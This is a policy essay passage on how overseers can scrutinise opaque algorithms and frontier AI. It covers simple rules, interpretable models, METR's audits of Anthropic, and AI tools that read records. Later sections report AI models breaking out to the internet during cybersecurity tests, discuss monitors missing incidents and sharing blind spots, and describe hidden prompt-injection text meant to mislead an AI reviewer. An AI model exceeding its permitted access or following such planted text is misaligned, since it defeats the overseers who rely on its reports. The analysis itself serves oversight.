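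Suppose a council publishes 60 pages about its housing tool. A resident who values her time at €15 an hour would need three hours to read them, at a cost of €45. A better rule would be worth €2,000 to her, but her objection has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing it about, so her expected gain is 20 cents. If 5,000 residents are in the same position, the better rule is worth €10 million to them together, but reading the document would still cost each of them more than her expected gain.

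A citizen has more reason to read a document about how decisions are made after she has been refused. If there is a one in ten chance that the document would reveal a mistake worth €2,000 in her own case, reading it has an expected value of €200. She is therefore far more likely to read the same page in a refusal letter than on a website a year earlier. Adding material can even reduce what people learn, since each extra page makes the one that matters harder to find.

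In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested how people treat long documents by asking 543 students to join a fictitious social network. The terms of service would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Nearly all of them missed a clause requiring them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

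Plenty of people follow politics out of interest or duty, which Downs's argument, taken strictly, doesn't account for. The argument does fit technical documents, which most people have little reason to read. Downs also expected people to rely on others who have a reason to gather information, such as journalists and interest groups, much as Lippmann expected only specialists to read the railways' accounts. A register that only 20 people read is therefore worth having if one of them is someone like De Liban, who can use it to challenge decisions on other people's behalf.

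### Harms that no one person can see

A resident could read every page of her file and still miss some harms. Suppose 5,000 eligible people apply from a city and 5,000 from the surrounding villages, and a model wrongly refuses 500 (10 per cent) in the city and 600 (12 per cent) in the villages. At the city's rate, the model would have approved 100 of those 600 villagers, but no letter or file shows which 100. Each of the 600 can find out, at best, that her own refusal was wrong, but not that living in a village made it more likely.

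Applicants would not discover the higher rate of wrong refusals in the villages by comparing their cases with their neighbours' either. Among 50 eligible applicants from each area, the expected number of wrong refusals is five in the city and six in the villages, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among 5,000 from each, the expected numbers are 500 and 600, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 500 times. But someone has to recheck the files to find out which refusals were wrong, and only the office or an auditor has all of them.

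This also limits what a campaign or a lawyer can find. De Liban's 150 cases were enough to expose absurd rules, because a single case, such as an amputee's, can do that. They could not have shown that the algorithm was slightly harder on one group than on another, since people whose hours went up had no reason to call a lawyer. ProPublica's reporters could find a racial gap in COMPAS because they had the scores and later records of thousands of people, which no single defendant had.

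Other harms are too small for each person to be worth an appeal. If a rounding rule costs 40,000 people €3 a month each, the office keeps €1.44 million a year that it owes them, but hardly anyone will appeal over €36 a year.

Larger shared harms can also go unnoticed when the people affected don't know one another. For years, the Post Office's sub-postmasters each thought they were the only one affected. People in the Arkansas programme did talk to each other, and hundreds complained, perhaps because the cuts all came from one change and were easy to compare, since everybody knew their old and new hours. Someone whose first application is rejected using a model has no earlier number to compare. *Medicaid Home-Based Care* estimates that about 4,000 of 8,000 people lost hours. If a fault had cut the hours of only 40 of them by the same amount, the problem might never have reached a lawyer.

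Private health insurers increasingly use algorithms to decide what care to pay for, and their patients are at least as scattered. *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises the work of Jennifer Oliva, a law professor who argues that regulators should require safety checks before insurers use such software. For harms like those in the village example, such checks are better than waiting for appeals, because the people harmed have nothing to base an appeal on.

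### What citizens can judge without knowing the mechanism

Fries did not think it mattered that most people couldn't understand his algorithm. He said his washing machine isn't simple either, and that at some point people would have to trust that "a bunch of smart people" had worked out the best way. Richard Eppink, the lawyer who fought Idaho's formula, thought that a system that can't be made understandable to the people it affects is not doing its job.

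The washing machine is a better comparison than Eppink allows. Its owner doesn't know how the drum is balanced, but she can see whether the clothes are clean, and she chose the machine and can replace it. A woman whose mother receives home care can likewise see that nobody came to turn her mother in bed, but she can't see whether the hours of care match the rule, and she can't go elsewhere.

Fries's argument works best for technical tasks, such as estimating how much more help one condition requires than another. But his algorithm set only the proportions between categories. The state decided how many hours each category received, and therefore how generous the programme was. The people who write the code have no special authority on whether 35 hours is enough for a bedridden 90-year-old woman, or on whether it is worse to give ten people too much help or one person too little, and a citizen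 needs no statistics to have a view on either question.

Two citizens' juries in England tested whether ordinary people can handle such choices when they are paid for their time. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, and researchers in Manchester organised them in early 2019. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population, and sat for five days. They heard from experts and considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution. For each use they voted on three systems, ranging from the most accurate, with no explanation of its decisions, to the least accurate, with a full explanation.

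The jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical cases, but in the other two they valued an explanation at least as much. They reasoned, sensibly, that a rejected applicant can learn from an explanation and do better next time, and that explanations help people find bias, but that an unexplained diagnosis is still useful to the patient if it is right. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, who published the results in 2021, noted that the jurors cared less about explanations in medicine than professionals often assume.

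Thirty-six jurors can't represent a country, and the organisers set the options they chose between. In practice a simple system is sometimes as accurate as an inscrutable one, so people don't always have to choose between accuracy and explanation. The juries also removed the obstacle that Downs described, by giving each person five days, experts to question and one of only eighteen votes. They show what citizens can do under those conditions, but are little evidence of what someone can do with a refusal letter after a day's work.

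The People's Panel on AI later considered broader questions. Its 11 members, drawn from the public, attended public events held around the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They called for a global body to govern AI that would include citizens as well as governments and companies, a British system of governance with citizens at its centre, and a safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI. Eleven people are hardly a representative sample, and recommendations this general are difficult for a minister to refuse or to carry out. The juries considered a narrower question and gave an answer that a hospital or an employer could use.

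Neither group could check the facts it was given. The jurors had to accept that one kidney-matching system was more accurate than another, as anyone in their place would. If a vendor had left diabetes out of the software, all 36 could have reasoned well and still voted for the wrong system.

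## Reducing what overseers have to understand

The citizens' juries could form a sensible view of kidney-matching systems without studying the software, but they had to trust whoever had measured its accuracy. Other overseers can make similar trade-offs by enforcing a simpler rule, insisting on a simpler system, sending in an outside examiner, or having an AI tool read the records.

### Simple rules for complicated banks

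In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) used data to argue for simpler bank rules. They compared two warning signs that supervisors could have read before the financial crisis. The leverage ratio is a bank's capital divided by its total assets, while the risk-weighted ratio is the Basel standards' measure of capital against risk-weighted assets. The first Basel agreement was 30 pages long, and a supervisor could work out the risk-weighted ratio with pen and paper. By the third, which was 616 pages long, the number of calculations for a large bank had grown from single figures to several million.

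The sample was about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. During the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. Beforehand, the risk-weighted ratios of these 37 banks did not differ significantly from those of the other banks, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average. In a statistical model that included both measures, only the leverage ratio helped to predict failure.

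Haldane and Madouros then repeated the comparison on about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 went into receivership. They got the opposite result. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, and the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. They offer two explanations. American banks already had to meet a leverage limit, so some may have chosen riskier assets, which only the risk-weighted ratio would show. Or the risks of small banks may be easier to estimate.

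To choose between them, they tested how well five standard indicators of a bank's health predicted failure. They fitted a formula to a random sample of the small banks, used it to predict failures among banks outside the sample, and repeated this 10,000 times. When fitted to 100 banks, the formula with all five indicators did worse than any one indicator alone, and even worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. When fitted to 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of liquidity (how much cash and how many government bonds a bank held). A formula with many adjustable numbers tends to fit chance patterns in a small sample that don't hold for other data, which statisticians call overfitting.

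This is good evidence that a complicated formula needs a lot of data, but it does not establish why the two ratios changed places. The result for large banks is also based on 37 failures in one crisis, and Haldane and Madouros took it from research that was still preliminary.

The main objection is that banks will game a simple rule. The Clearing House, a banking industry group, argued in *TCH Publishes Research Note on Shortcoming of the Leverage Ratio* (2016) that a leverage requirement gives banks a reason to hold riskier assets, and that many banks with excellent leverage ratios had failed anyway. Consider a hypothetical bank with €100 billion, which it can hold in government bonds, which the risk-weighted rule treats as riskless, or in business loans, which that rule counts in full. The leverage rule requires capital equal to 4 per cent of all the bank's assets, while the risk-weighted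 rule requires 8 per cent of the loans alone.

| What the bank holds | Leverage rule alone | Risk-weighted rule alone | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| €80 billion of bonds, €20 billion of loans | €4 billion | €1.6 billion | €4 billion |
| €20 billion of bonds, €80 billion of loans | €4 billion | €6.4 billion | €6.4 billion |

The bank could quadruple its loans without adding capital if only the leverage rule applied. Under the risk-weighted rule alone, the cautious bank would have only €1.6 billion to absorb losses if its bonds proved riskier than expected. Haldane and Madouros conceded the point about gaming and recommended putting the two ratios on a more equal footing. But they also noted that detailed risk weights give banks almost unlimited room for manoeuvre, so a complicated rule doesn't protect against gaming either.

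Other researchers defended risk weights. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, looked for signs that banks had manipulated the weights, but found that the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor of failure in some circumstances. A reply to Haldane on the policy site VoxEU blamed supervisors' failure to spot the imbalances and act promptly more than the method of setting capital. This concern applies to every simple measure, since a low ratio has no effect unless someone acts on it.

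Simple rules are also imprecise. A minimum leverage ratio high enough to catch every weak bank would burden many sound ones. Haldane and Madouros estimate that the largest banks would have needed a ratio above 7 per cent to guard against failure in the global financial crisis, but that about 4 per cent would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms. Basel III set the minimum at 3 per cent.

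A rule barring agencies from demanding repayment without payslips for the fortnight in question would have stopped Robodebt, and nobody enforcing it would have needed to understand how the computer matched the tax records. The agency would have had to give up some genuine debts that it could not document, but that is probably better than billing people who owe nothing.

AI law already contains rules of this kind. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and an official can check a figure against that limit without knowing how the model works. But a developer might stop just short of the limit, or train a smaller model and let it compute for longer each time someone uses it. Such gaming usually leaves evidence. Officials should suspect that the number no longer measures what the legislature cared about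 if many firms report figures just inside the limit, or if the figures improve while complaints do not fall.

### Separable parts and readable models

A public buyer can also ask for a system that is easier to understand. The contract can require near-decomposability, which lets an overseer inspect modules one at a time.

The council's housing tool used a language model to convert each doctor's letter into medical points. The council could instead have the model only list the relevant facts in the letter, and use a published table to convert those facts into points. The tool would store each list before using it. For the father who fell 148 places, a correct list would read "child struggles to breathe at night, damp bedroom, no diagnosis". A housing officer could compare that list with the letter in a couple of minutes, without knowing anything about the model, and could see if the breathing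 trouble had been left out.

Checking 300 letters a month at two minutes each would take ten hours. The council would also lose any information in a letter that doesn't fit on a list, such as how worried the doctor sounded. And the separation works only while people maintain it. If the vendor later lets the points table read the letters directly, to fix some awkward case, the stored lists will no longer explain the scores, even though they will look the same as before.

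When a model makes the important judgement itself, the buyer can ask for an interpretable model, whose users can follow how each fact changes the result. For data in tables, such as age, income and previous claims, recent evidence suggests that interpretable models are often only slightly less accurate than others, if at all, though many people assume they must be worse. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven kinds of interpretable model with seven commonly used kinds of machine learning on twenty sets of tabular data. The interpretable models were additive, which means that each factor makes a separate contribution that can be drawn as a curve. After 68,500 runs, the researchers concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

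Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed in 2018 that a formula using only a person's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, the secret tool that produced the score in Eric Loomis's sentencing report. Both were right roughly two-thirds of the time. This reflects how hard reoffending is to predict as much as the merits of simple formulas, but it leaves little reason for a court to accept a method it can't examine.

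Interpretability can also expose dangerous mistakes that accuracy figures don't reveal. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on pneumonia patients' records that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where good treatment improved their survival. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. In an additive model, a doctor could see how asthma affected the predicted risk and remove that effect.

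A readable model that is somewhat less accurate than an opaque one may still lead to fewer wrong decisions if people catch more of its mistakes. Suppose the opaque model gets 1,000 of 20,000 claims wrong and the readable one gets 1,200 wrong. If staff and applicants catch 10 per cent of the opaque model's mistakes and 30 per cent of the readable one's, 900 mistakes remain with the opaque model and 840 with the readable one. These figures are invented, and experiments on explanations give only modest grounds for expecting people to catch so many more. If they caught only 20 per cent of the readable model's mistakes, 960 would remain, more than with the opaque model.

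Opaque models are easiest to replace with interpretable ones when the data come in tables. No additive model analyzes a doctor's letter or a scan as well as a large neural network does, so an interpretable replacement for these tasks may be much less accurate or may not exist. Vendors also have a commercial reason to resist interpretable models, because competitors can copy a formula that anyone can read.

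A readable model is also not necessarily a good one. Robodebt's flawed rule of dividing annual income by 26 was very easy to interpret, yet the people in charge kept using it.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

Simple rules and readable formulas are little help with the most advanced AI models, which even their developers cannot fully interpret. Overseers of these models depend on examiners with access inside the companies that develop them. The most closely watched examiner is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and reviews what their developers say about risk.

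An examiner can catch mistakes that no reader of a published report would find. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its model, and METR found that the report counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

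In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend. Anthropic's August report had argued that this risk was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave. Those limits offer no reassurance about the next model, which may be more capable.

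They could not confidently rule out misalignment, and called the report "far from adequate" for that purpose. They also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This matters because the reliability of a clean result depends on how often the methods detect danger. Suppose 10 out of 100 assessed models are dangerous. If the methods detect five of them, 95 models get a clean result and 5 of those are dangerous, or one in 19. If the methods detect nine, only one in 91 is dangerous, so a finding of no serious risk would be wrong about a fifth as often.

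The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models themselves. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have overestimated the company's monitoring, and could not have discovered the mistake by reading more carefully.

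METR's terms changed from one piece of work to the next.

| Published in 2026 | What METR could examine | What Anthropic controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September: tests of the model Mythos 5.1 | The model for ten working days, benchmark scores, written answers and one interview | It could review and edit METR's summary |
| 20 October: review of the misalignment section | The internal risk report | It could veto the review or redact it, but made no redactions |
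| 5 November: assessment of how far AI was speeding up research | Benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers | It could redact non-public information, but METR could say that it had |

METR (2026) noted that the agreement for the September tests was unpaid. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on an earlier model, Mythos 5, and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. Doing so required harder tasks, which access alone would not have provided.

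METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had the best access and the most heavily redacted result. It reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusion. Most of its team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But the public can't check how much weight the hidden evidence deserved. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) quotes METR as admitting that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". He also notes that the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

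Such secrecy can make an accurate public report misleading. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A legislator who read only the public version would have pictured something quite different from 1.97.

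In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR's review prompted this.

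### Duties to report and to submit to audits

Anthropic invited METR in, but a law can make outside scrutiny compulsory, or at least require companies to report serious incidents themselves. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. According to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. For the smallest company covered, the maximum first fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

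A state official who receives such reports doesn't have to watch every model, but she has to trust the developer to notice its own incidents. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. If a reporting deadline runs from the day of discovery, a company in that position could meet a 72-hour limit and still report about seven months after the incident. An official who receives no reports can't tell whether there were no incidents or the developer missed them, so she needs another source of information, such as whistleblowers or the owners of damaged systems.

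Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law in the US to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). An auditor who returns every year can ask what happened to the previous year's recommendations, but a developer may release several models between audits.

### Who checks the auditor

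*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, conflicts of interest would probably force METR to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company could not take away.

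METR's findings suggest that it doesn't simply approve what it sees, since it told the public that a risk report was inadequate and that a threshold might already have been crossed. But one evaluator's good conduct is not a safeguard, and the point about authority still holds. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have roughly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the company would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. The arrangement removes one of the problems with the October review, but it also puts the examiners in daily contact with the people they examine. Perrow objected to the same closeness in the researchers who lived aboard the aircraft carriers.

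Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can check it, form their own views, and tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Her standard is hard to meet in practice. METR explained its methods in its report on the Hugging Face break-in but left out the prompts and code, and six weeks after her essay, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in the November assessment.

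A second opinion is still possible under that kind of secrecy. Illinois, for instance, could let another qualified examiner, bound by the same confidentiality, repeat a random tenth of an auditor's work each year. The state could also choose the auditor and collect the fee from the developer, so that the auditor would not risk losing a client by being critical. Comparing several companies also helps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one pilot exercise, so readers can notice when one company cannot show what another can.

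Over time, a legislature can judge auditors by comparing their predictions with what happens. If an auditor writes down which failures she thinks are unlikely, and her clients keep having them, the legislature can see that her judgment is poor without understanding her audits. This works only for failures that happen often enough to be counted, whereas the law is mainly meant to prevent catastrophes that have not happened yet.

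### AI tools that read the records

The records that investigators need to read are growing far faster than their staff, and AI tools can already do some of this reading. In 2025, the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Consult sorted the responses into themes, and the government said the results were nearly identical to those of officials who did the same work by hand. The researchers who mapped the AI supply chain also had a language model read their documents, and they found few errors in the sample they checked.

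Both jobs tolerate a few mistakes, because one misfiled response hardly alters a theme. An investigator looking for a single break-in needs a tool that almost never misses. The best-measured case comes from a company examining itself. After the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic looked for others in its records of what its models had done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches:

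| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Records covered | About 141,000 | About 481 million |
| Method | An AI agent searched them | A scan for signs of internet access, then Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records it flagged |
| Result | Three incidents | The same three, the fourth, and no others as serious |

At two minutes a record, one person would need almost 200 working years to read the records Claude reviewed, so no regulator could have reviewed them by hand.

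The first search also shows how this method fails. It missed a set of records that also involved internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident, and its results gave no sign of the gap. Staff came across the missing records in August while assembling files for METR, so preparing for an outside examiner exposed an error by the AI tool that its operators had not noticed.

The second, much broader search found all four known incidents again. That is encouraging, but four incidents make a small test. A tool that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Claude also saw only what the first stage passed on, so an incident that left no web address or similar trace might never have reached it.

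An overseer can estimate how many incidents a tool misses by planting some herself. If she hides 100 invented break-ins among a million harmless records and the tool finds 93, she can expect it to miss about 7 per cent of similar break-ins. Reading a random sample of the records the tool didn't flag is less useful when incidents are rare. If she reads 300 of them and finds nothing, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the unflagged records contain an incident, but 1 per cent of Anthropic's unflagged records would be more than 4.7 million.

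Planted cases show how well a tool finds the kinds of failure its testers thought of, but not whether it is biased when assessing its own maker. Anthropic used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude, and the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. This may be useful, but a reviewing model will miss problems that fall in a blind spot it shares with the model under review. A regulator that bought the same model to examine the company would have the same problem, and would also be paying the firm it supervised.

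Buying from a competitor avoids part of this conflict, although competitors train their models in similar ways and may share some weaknesses. Two tools that each miss one incident in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but will still miss one in ten if they miss the same incidents. A public body can instead run a freely available model on its own computers. It may be less capable, but no supplier can withdraw it, or replace it overnight as happened to the housing tool. A regulator that depended on Anthropic's newest models would have lost its tool when the American government briefly restricted them in June 2026.

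Documents can also be written to mislead an AI reader. A file may contain hidden text that instructs the model to describe the file as harmless, a trick known as prompt injection. A company under investigation would take a serious risk by trying this, but it could lawfully learn which phrasing the regulator's tool tends to miss. The overseer should therefore keep the tool's settings confidential and have people read at least some important files from beginning to end.

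With those precautions, AI readers seem well worth using to find documents for a person to examine. It is much harder to justify using them as the final check, particularly when they report no problems. A person can check a flagged record in minutes, but to confirm that there are no other problems in 481 million records, they would need another tool or a great deal of trust in the AI reader.

The choice of method depends on what causes the opacity. The table uses Burrell's three causes and adds a fourth, the complexity that arises between the parts of a system.

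| Method | Secrecy | Lack of technical training | A model nobody can interpret | Many interacting parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | Only if firms must publish the figure | Yes, because anyone can compare it with the limit | Yes, if it concerns results | Partly, since harm can shift to parts it ignores |
| Modules with recorded handovers | Only if the overseer can demand the records | Partly | Shows what went in and came out | Yes, while the parts stay separate |
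| Interpretable model | Only if the seller discloses it | Largely | Yes, mainly for data in tables | No |
| Outside examiner | Yes for the examiner, less for the public | Yes | Only by testing behaviour | Partly, within the access granted |
| Incident reports | Partly, for incidents the firm notices | Partly | No | Show where to start looking |
| AI tool that reads records | No | Yes, if someone can check its work | No | Yes, if the records exist |
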